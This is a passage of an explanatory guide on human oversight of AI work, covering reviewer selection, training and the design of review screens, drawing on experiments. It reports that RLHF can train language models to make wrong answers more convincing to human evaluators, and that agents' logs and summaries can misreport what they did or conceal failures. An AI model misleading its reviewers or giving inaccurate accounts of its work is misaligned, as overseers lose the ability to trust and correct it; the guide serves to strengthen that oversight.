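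The result was reversed in one of the five tasks, where the website gave the false impression that users had to register an account. People avoided this 40% of the time when working alone and 25% when supervising. Participants tended to regard compulsory registration as normal, so they may not have seen the agent stopping at the registration page as a warning.

The experiment counted ending a task as avoiding the manipulation. Every website in it was manipulative, so the results can't show how often the same caution would have stopped a good purchase.

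### Answers trained to win approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so its answers score higher. If these people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the reward model will tend to score both highly. Training can then make the language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

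In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects human reviewers. They compared people's judgements of outputs from two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about stories, and the other wrote programs. They ran the story experiment twice, once with a reward model trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about these stories, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed two simple tests, which stood in for the tests that people tended to write.

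The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each. They saw the question, two possible answers, the model's choice with its argument, and the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is too much to read properly in three minutes. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and didn't tell anyone which version of the model had produced an output.

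| Output checked | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story answers, reward from judgements of these stories | 59% | 35% |
| Story answers, reward from general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

These rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. In the first story experiment, people's judgements of all the outputs were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

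People were still trying after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the stories as they had before and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. The untrained story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on testing, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote.

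### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people, but dispute whether the original experiment shows this happening under ordinary conditions. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only the first part of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how plausible its argument sounded.

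Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story experiments with the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward increased. They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers or run the corrected training for the other story experiment.

Their objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that many companies shorten texts in training, and that human judges with limited time can't check a long document either.

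The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models this misleading. But people still missed many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another, with the same time limit and similar effort. A catch rate measured on one model therefore may not hold for its successor, whatever made the successor's mistakes more convincing.

Newer research supports part of the mechanism. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time. Across all the stylistic features in the study, their preference conflicted with that of most people in 39.4% of evaluations. Training can therefore favour a style that many reviewers don't like. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that human raters and reward models favour lists, bold text,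 links and answers that match the user's views. Longer answers also score better, and much of the measured gain from this kind of training comes from length. These results concern preferences, not how many more faults a reviewer misses when a current model writes the answer. They suggest that a reviewer shouldn't treat a tidy layout or a long, well-organised argument as evidence that the content is right.

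### Omissions and other types of fault

The limited evidence on people doesn't show that omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. Both rates are worryingly low, though this is one study of one kind of document.

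AI checkers seem to have particular trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together, the models and tools caught 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. If an organisation uses an AI checker before the human reviewer, the checker may therefore catch many of the incorrect statements but leave the reviewer to find the omissions.

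| Work checked | Type of fault | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to patients, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Omissions and factual errors | about 25–33% for each |
| Functions in *Looks Fine to Me* | Requirements that the ready-made checks didn't cover | 39% (8–75% by task) |
| Assertions in Kaufman and colleagues | Incorrect logic | 49% |
| Story answers in Wen and colleagues | Wrong answer with a supporting argument | 53–59% before RLHF, 30–35% after |
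| Programs in Wen and colleagues | Any error that makes a program fail its full tests | 70% before RLHF, 52% after |

The rows differ in their reviewers, time limits and base rates, so their order isn't a ranking of difficulty. Only Kaufman and colleagues report a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people caught more faults in programs they could run than in arguments about stories they had no time to read. Being able to test the output independently may explain part of the difference. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could also run their programs, and they caught only 39% of the silent faults. The researchers had chosen faults that passed the ready-made checks, so running the code helped only participants who thought of a different test.

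## Choosing the reviewer

A reviewer usually needs some knowledge of the work to think of a test that would expose a fault. This is the main reason to choose someone who could have done the task without the AI system. The alternative is an oversight specialist trained to recognise AI failures. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) name these as the two kinds of people who typically take the role.

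### Task expert or oversight specialist

A task expert knows requirements that nobody wrote down. Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who are better at telling when a system's diagnosis is wrong if they have a lot of experience with the disease. An AI specialist might know that language models invent references, but not that a dose is too high for a child.

The first argument for a specialist is that experts asked to oversee a system may redo its work. Faas and colleagues gave 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all with grading experience, a set of student answers that an AI system had already graded. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the system's. They couldn't finish, and found the work frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them revert to old grading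 habits.

Afterwards, the participants suggested checking only the answers where the system was likely to be weak, such as unusual answers and those with zero or full marks. These were guesses, and a specialist who had studied the system's failures would have better grounds for choosing. However, the workshops included no specialists and didn't count the errors participants caught. Regrading every answer is also sound if the reviewer has enough time.

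A specialist's knowledge can go out of date. Wen and colleagues found that further training made a model's wrong answers harder to recognise, so a specialist who has learned one version's typical mistakes may miss those of the next.

A reasonable default is to choose a task expert and teach them how the system fails, because a system's common failures are usually quicker to learn than medicine or accounting. A specialist in AI failures makes more sense when faults look similar across tasks, as when an agent exceeds its permissions. This is a judgement about training effort, since neither source compares the two kinds of reviewer on catch rates.

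An expert may also have a stake in the result. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both correct unfairness in an AI system's shortlist and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness requires inviting people who seem less suitable. An equally skilled colleague who isn't filling the vacancy would be a better reviewer.

### Skill in the task

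In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of programmers who oversaw a coding agent, those who rated themselves as more proficient in Python resolved more of the silent faults:

| Self-rated proficiency | People | Silent faults resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (can read and write simple scripts) | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate (comfortable with functions, data structures and common libraries) | 23 | 39.1% |
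| Advanced (comfortable writing complex programs) | 7 | 57.1% |

The top and bottom groups are very small. Each person faced two silent faults, so the six beginners resolved 2 of 12 and the seven advanced programmers resolved 8 of 14. If the beginners had resolved one more and the advanced programmers one fewer, the gap would have been 25 percentage points instead of 40. The rank correlation between proficiency and resolution was 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match between the two orderings, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

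Some of the gap may also come from differences in skill at repairing faults rather than noticing them. Participants recognised four faults that they didn't fix. If beginners recognised all four, they noticed half of their faults, which is close to the advanced programmers' rate.

Experience with AI agents didn't predict how many faults people resolved (p > 0.48). Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were no more thorough or successful than the others. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but an employer still has little reason to treat daily use of agents as a qualification for overseeing them.

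Skill also helps only if the reviewer looks, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about security problems with agents often didn't look.

### Trust and AI literacy

One way to choose a reviewer is to look for someone distrustful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. When asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, for example, the chatbot might name a species of mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

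The researchers measured trust in chatbots with four questions, and chatbot literacy by asking how familiar people were with seven AI-related items. The table shows how each factor was associated with people's answers. The figures are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people. A ratio of 1 means no association. If someone would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 60% and a ratio of 0.7 lowers it to about 41%.

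| Factor | Right answer when the chatbot was wrong | Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | Agreed with the chatbot when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.69 | 2.03 | 1.72 |
| Chatbot literacy | 1.51 | 0.86 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Confidence in own answer | 1.46 | 0.75 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 0.64 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
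| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 2.48 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The last two columns are closest to a reviewer's decision to accept an item. People with more trust agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust had almost no association with accuracy. In signal-detection terms, more trust was mainly associated with a higher criterion rather than lower sensitivity. An employer who picks the most distrustful applicant can therefore expect more catches and more false alarms.

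This may explain an apparent conflict with Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). In their study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Trust in AI didn't significantly predict accuracy. Their accuracy score also combined faulty and sound items, so opposite effects of trust on the two could have cancelled out.

The evidence for literacy is weaker than the first column of the table suggests. When the chatbot was wrong, more literate people were better at finding the right answer but not clearly less likely to accept the chatbot's. Literacy may therefore be of little help to a reviewer who only has to stop faults. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant association between accuracy and either familiarity with AI tools or frequency of use.

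Frequent chatbot users in Yazan and colleagues' study had higher literacy (a correlation of 0.41) but also more trust (0.33). These were associated with opposite results when the chatbot was wrong, which may be one reason experience with AI predicts so little.

The researchers measured trust and literacy after the questions, so the results may have influenced the ratings. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three mistakes might report less trust in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports that people detected fewer errors in AI reasoning when they trusted that particular output more. But people who miss an error have less reason to distrust what they read, so the result doesn't show that distrustful people make better reviewers.

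Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was largely a personal habit. In Yazan and colleagues' study, 82 people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People with high trust were much less likely to open them. But the number of these pages a person opened didn't predict their accuracy, so an applicant who truthfully says they always check may still miss as many faults as someone who doesn't.

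### Thinking style

Two questionnaires seem well suited to choosing a reviewer. One measures *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The other measures *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously.

Ghosh and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking in an experiment that also tested prompts designed to force deliberation. People with a higher need for cognition had slightly higher odds of judging the AI's work correctly (odds ratio 1.21), but the 95% interval ran from 0.98 to 1.48, so there may be no effect. For actively open-minded thinking, the ratio was 0.72 (0.60 to 0.86), which would mean that more open-minded people were less accurate.

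That second result is surprising and may be reversed. One of the deliberation prompts had the highest accuracy of the four conditions in the raw data but the lowest in the statistical model. Tasks with planted errors had lower accuracy in the raw data but higher accuracy in the model. Both reversals would make sense if the model predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, open-minded people were more accurate (a ratio of about 1.4) and people with a high need for cognition were perhaps slightly less so. Until someone checks the coding, neither questionnaire is a sound basis for choosing a reviewer.

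Sterz and colleagues also expect conscientious people, who are disciplined and orderly, to make better overseers. The idea is plausible, but they argue for it from theory and don't test it.

### Self-assessed competence

Asking applicants how good they are at the job is quick, but the answers are hard to interpret. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how people judge their own ability when they work with AI. In one study it covers, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems like those in law school admission tests. With help from a language model, participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Weak performers tend to overestimate themselves the most when working without AI, but this pattern was much weaker or absent with AI, so an unusually high self-rating wasn't a reliable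 sign of a weak performer.

Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice, which for a reviewer would mean more false alarms. But in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking about AI output. Both could be true of the same person, because someone who examines everything sceptically may reject sound items as well as faulty ones.

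Feeling familiar with a subject can even be a bad sign. Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. The programmers who rated their Python skill highly, however, resolved more faults. One difference is that the programmers rated things they could do, such as writing complex programs, while the chatbot users rated a feeling about a topic. An application form should therefore ask applicants what they have done rather than how well they know the field.

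### What people count as unsafe

Applicants also differ in what they think a reviewer should stop. The DICES dataset, published by Lora Aroyo and colleagues in 2023, contains safety ratings of conversations with a chatbot. In one part, more than 100 people in the United States, of varied age, gender and ethnicity, rated the same 350 conversations. The dataset keeps each person's ratings instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, so researchers can see where different groups disagree. An organisation that lets one person decide alone is choosing among those views when it picks the reviewer.

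In Faas and colleagues' workshops, one grader looked for answers with too many points but felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group thought extra points did students no harm and looked for students whom the AI system had wrongly failed. Either could notice every error and still have a low catch rate, as could any reviewer who disagrees with the answer key.

The tester needs to know what the person saw to tell whether they failed to notice something or hold different values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a check in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that would suit this purpose. They prepared AI replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Before the experiment, 42 people read the replies and identified what each one recommended and which value it appealed to. The researchers required at least 85%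 of these answers to be right, and accuracy to differ by no more than 5% between people who shared the reply's value and people who didn't. Readers could therefore recognise what a reply expressed whether or not they agreed with it.

A selection test can use the same approach for contested material. After an applicant accepts or stops an item, the tester asks them to describe anything in it that the organisation's written standard might cover. If an applicant accepted an insulting output and describes the insult, they noticed it and judged it acceptable, but if they describe nothing unusual, they probably missed it. The tester should ask after the decision, because asking earlier would tell the applicant what to look for. The tester should also ask about some sound items, to identify applicants who find a problem in everything.

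An applicant who noticed the insult can then judge the item again by the written standard, and if they apply it correctly, their personal view needn't rule them out. Some views should still disqualify an applicant. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides high rankings for people of colour. That person might be excellent at spotting the system's errors and still make its decisions worse.

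### A work sample

None of these traits predicts detection well enough to choose one person over another. A better method is a work sample, in which applicants review the kind of material they would see in the job, including items with planted faults and items without faults. All applicants should review the same items with the same tools and time limits, without knowing how many faults there are.

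An applicant's score depends strongly on which faults are in the test. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts rated how far they agreed with an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Some of those scores were planted errors. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. An applicant tested mostly on large errors could look nearly twice as good as an equally skilled one tested mostly on small errors.

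The sample should also include omissions. They were the hardest type of error to detect in *Critical or Compliant?*, although physicians checking messages to patients caught them about as often as factual errors.

The tester should score a reviewer's performance on faulty and sound items separately. In *EduPanel*, the experts gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time. If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

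For accept-or-stop decisions, suppose two applicants each review 20 faults and 40 sound items:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound items stopped | 2 of 40 (5%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| d′ | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.6 | −0.5 |

B catches more faults but is worse at telling them from sound items. If A stopped items readily enough to match B's false-alarm rate of 40%, A would catch about 97% of the faults. A is usually the better choice, because it may be easier to get someone to stop more items than to improve their judgement. If A can't be persuaded to stop more, B might still suit a job where a miss is very serious and a false alarm hardly matters.

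Applicants know they are taking a test and see far more faults than they would at work, so the results are more useful for comparing applicants than for predicting anyone's catch rate on the job.

### Why the retest matters

The best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose 20 applicants all have a true catch rate of 70%, and each sees 20 faults. On average they will catch 14. The chance that a particular applicant catches 18 or more is only about 3.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 51%:

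1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

The organisation would then have a 50% chance of finding someone who seems to catch at least 90% of faults, even though every applicant misses 30%. If it hired that person and planned for a 10% miss rate, three times as many faults would get through as it expected.

A retest on new items identifies most of these lucky scores. The applicant who caught 18 the first time has a 3.5% chance of scoring that high again, and will catch 14 on average. The items must be new because an applicant could repeat a high score by remembering the first set.

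A good applicant can also score below weaker ones by chance. Suppose one of the 20 has a true catch rate of 85% and the other 19 are still at 70%. The better applicant has about a 40% chance of catching 18 or more, and the chance that at least one of the others will is about 50%. An organisation that retests only the top scorer will often miss the better applicant, so it should retest several of the top scorers, perhaps five.

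The organisation should set the pass marks for catches and false alarms before the retest. If it takes the highest of the five new scores, it is again choosing partly for luck, though less than before. The retest score alone is a better estimate of the chosen person's ability than an average of both scores, because the first score includes some of the luck that got them onto the shortlist.

Applicants shouldn't learn their first results until they have finished the retest. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did better after learning their results, so if only some applicants knew which faults they had missed, the retest would partly measure who had received this feedback.

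## Training the reviewer and presenting the material

A task expert who becomes a reviewer still has to learn how the AI system fails. The easiest way to train reviewers is to warn them that the system sometimes makes mistakes. Letting them deal with actual failures takes more work, but an experiment with an older kind of automation suggests that it is far more effective, at least for the kind of failure they practise on.

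### Warnings and first-hand experience

In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and suggested a repair. The students could look up tank levels, gas flows and other readings to check the aid.

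All the students practised finding faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave students feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were small (about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

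When the alarm failed a second time, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked the fault). The first group seems to have learned from one failure during the test what it hadn't learned from the warning, but a reviewer who learns this way at work has to miss a real fault first.

The training didn't help with the aid's other function, diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but in an exploratory analysis they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. By analogy, practice on invented facts may not make a reviewer better at noticing missing steps.

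The students who recognised the wrong diagnosis had already been checking more carefully. For the first nine faults, they looked at 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, while the others looked at 49%. In Yazan and colleagues' chatbot study, however, people who opened more pages weren't more accurate. The results may differ because Bahner and colleagues counted only the readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis. Training should therefore teach reviewers which evidence would settle a question, as well as the habit of checking. This won't prevent every miss, because about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at all the readings that contradicted it.

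A review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that experts are susceptible too. This fits the experiment, in which training reduced one kind of miss and had no effect on another.

### Practice with X-ray images

Airport screeners do a job similar to a reviewer's. They decide whether to stop a bag, rarely see a real threat, and don't know in advance what one will look like.

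In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 novices search X-ray images of bags for knives. Each session had 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife, and the novices learned after each decision whether it was right. They searched for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for four unfamiliar ones in the fifth.

| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
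|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate when the eyes landed on the knife | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Average time to pass a safe bag | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |
| d′, from the average rates | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A little over half of the gain in catch rate carried over to the new knives. Because the new targets were still knives, the experiment doesn't show whether practice would have helped with a gun or a bomb.

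Practice made people better at recognising a knife but no more likely to look at it. They looked at about two-thirds of the knives throughout. Experienced radiologists, however, are more likely than interns to look at the abnormal part of a mammogram. McCarley and colleagues point out that anatomy is similar from one patient to the next, whereas the contents of bags vary. Material with a fixed layout, such as a payment form, may also let a reviewer learn where to look.

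People can also be taught what safe items look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and could then search effectively for threats in a simulated screening task. This approach suits reviewing agents' commands because nobody can list every dangerous one. It might also reduce false alarms. Players of the browser game often blocked the deletion of old build files, probably because many didn't know it was routine.

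According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training, and international regulations require both. A reviewer of AI systems also needs new examples when the model changes, because its mistakes may change too.

### Training for current AI systems

The evidence from current AI is much more limited. In a 12-person study that preceded the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, users accepted plausible outputs without checking them thoroughly and noticed these lapses only afterwards. Trainees may therefore need someone to show them what they missed.

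*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, draws on earlier research to describe shortcuts that training could address. Some developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The paper also argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire them. If so, reviewers should regularly do some of the work without the system.

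A sensible course would mix faultless items with items containing several kinds of fault, including omissions, and explain the correct answer after each decision. The trainer should reserve one or two kinds of fault for the final test. If, for example, the catch rate rises from 50% to 80% for the practised kinds but only from 50% to 60% for the others, the organisation should expect a rate closer to 60% when the system fails in a new way.

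### Errors hidden in long traces

Training can't make up for a screen that hides the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of how a Microsoft agent should present its work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company as participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

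In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using this standard trace. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to compare the cost of aquarium tickets with annual passes. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's, so they aren't miss rates.

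The aquarium task gives a small indication of how often people noticed a particular error. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to "just trust it".

A trace can be inaccurate. In one of the pizza orders, the log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Participants also found the traces wordy and repetitive, and some struggled to follow what was happening when they returned to a task.

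### Three shorter displays

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. The full trace was always available too.

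| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The specification display looks best, but people also took longest with it, and each display was used with a different set of tasks. With only two wrong results per display, an easier pair could explain much of the difference. The apparent advantage of citations over the flowchart may not reflect greater sensitivity, because people also rejected more correct results with citations, and d′ is about 1 for both. For the specification, d′ is about 2.1 with the usual correction for a perfect score.

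### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves.

The aquarium task helps explain the mistake. A sensible way to calculate the saving is to find the prices of the passes and tickets, work out what the tickets would cost for four visits, and subtract the price of the passes. If the agent guesses the child's price, the plan is still sensible but the answer may be wrong. A reviewer who asks "Is this how I would do it?" will say yes, because the question is about the method and the agent's error was in carrying it out.

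A summary makes this kind of fault harder to see. A box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the prices or made one up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures.

Leaving out the process would cause other problems. Some participants used it to find errors, such as a flowchart with no step for one of the user's criteria. Participants with the specification display returned to the original trace more often than those with the other two displays, and some found the requirements confusing without that context. A reviewer needs to see enough of the process to spot a wrong method, and needs direct evidence for the steps where a wrong value would change the result.

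### A faster interface with the same catch rate

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four results with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the results were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, when participants correctly rejected a wrong result, they took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. The gap is 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62, so g is about −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8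 a large one.

| | Standard trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all results | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in speed is uncertain because its interval includes zero, and the gain was smaller across all results (g = −0.29). The paper doesn't list catch rates, but its averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because false alarms fell from two to none.

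The rise in confidence is more worrying. Participants missed as many faults as before but were surer of their wrong answers, and a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again. The green ticks on the checklists may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported it as complete.

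Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life, so catch rates could be lower outside the laboratory.

### What the reviewer should see

A review screen should start with the requirement in the user's own words. An agent's paraphrase can leave out a condition, and the reviewer would then check the result against the wrong standard. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, catch rates were higher with the fuller prompts, which included the user's original instructions. Faas and colleagues found that reviewers also wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, so the screen should show what the reviewer must decide.

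The exact action or result comes next, followed by the evidence for it, which should come from the original source wherever possible. For example, the contents of the pizza basket are better evidence than a log entry about them.

The screen should list the assumptions that could change the answer. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A line reading "Assumed: not Washington residents" would have given the other ten a chance to notice too.

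The hardest thing to show is what the agent didn't check. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The display should therefore separate "not found" from "contradicted". A missing delivery note may mean the goods never arrived or the agent looked in the wrong folder, and the reviewer needs to know that the question is open.

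The material has to be short enough to read. Even with the improved interface, participants found the amount of it overwhelming. Open questions and the most important assumptions should come first, with details a click away.

### Machine-written critiques and warnings

A second AI model can examine the work and point the reviewer to possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with code. They trained a model called CriticGPT partly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false problems than it did.

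An AI critic that raises the catch rate may also raise the false-alarm rate, because the problems it invents can lead a reviewer to stop sound work. A person who checks each criticism can limit this. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The third Microsoft study tested assisted reviewers more recently, although the aid was a set of checklists that people wrote by hand. The checklists showed participants which requirements the agent had met and where to look, but the catch rate stayed at 13 of 24. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

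A list of warnings can narrow attention in the same way. The reviewer deals with the flagged items and treats the rest as safe. In the spacecraft experiment, for example, most of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault that came without an alarm.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of faults. With a warning tool, the reviewer catches 90% of the faults it flags but only 20% of the others:

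catch rate = 0.9 × share flagged + 0.2 × share not flagged

If the tool flags 80% of faults, the reviewer catches 76% overall. If it flags only half, the reviewer catches 55%, which is fewer than without the tool. The break-even point is about 57%. These numbers are invented, but an organisation can measure its own by testing the reviewer separately on faults that the tool flags and faults that it misses.

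Each warning should point to the evidence behind it, so the reviewer can quickly reject an invented problem. The tool should also list what it didn't examine, and it shouldn't show a green tick for the whole item just because it raised no warnings. Reviewers should practise with both false and missing warnings, because the spacecraft experiments suggest that experience of one failure doesn't protect against the other.

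### A payment to review

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers. An employee has told it: "Pay Harlow Print's September invoice if the total matches our order and the goods have arrived." The agent is about to send £4,860.

A payment like this is a good candidate for human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people continue to review high-impact, irreversible or external ones. It also says reviewers need the authority to stop an agent's action or roll it back.

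A basic approval prompt might read "Pay £4,860 to Harlow Print?" with buttons to allow or deny. A better screen would look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Your decision | Whether this payment may go out now | Company policy |
| Requirement | "Pay Harlow Print's September invoice if the total matches our order and the goods have arrived." | The employee's message |
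| Proposed action | Send £4,860 today to the account ending 4471. The company may not be able to recover the money. | The payment form |
| Evidence | Invoice: £4,860, account ending 4471. Order: £4,860. Supplier record: account ending 9032, last used in August. | Links to the three documents |
| Assumption | The account on the invoice replaces the one on record. | The agent |
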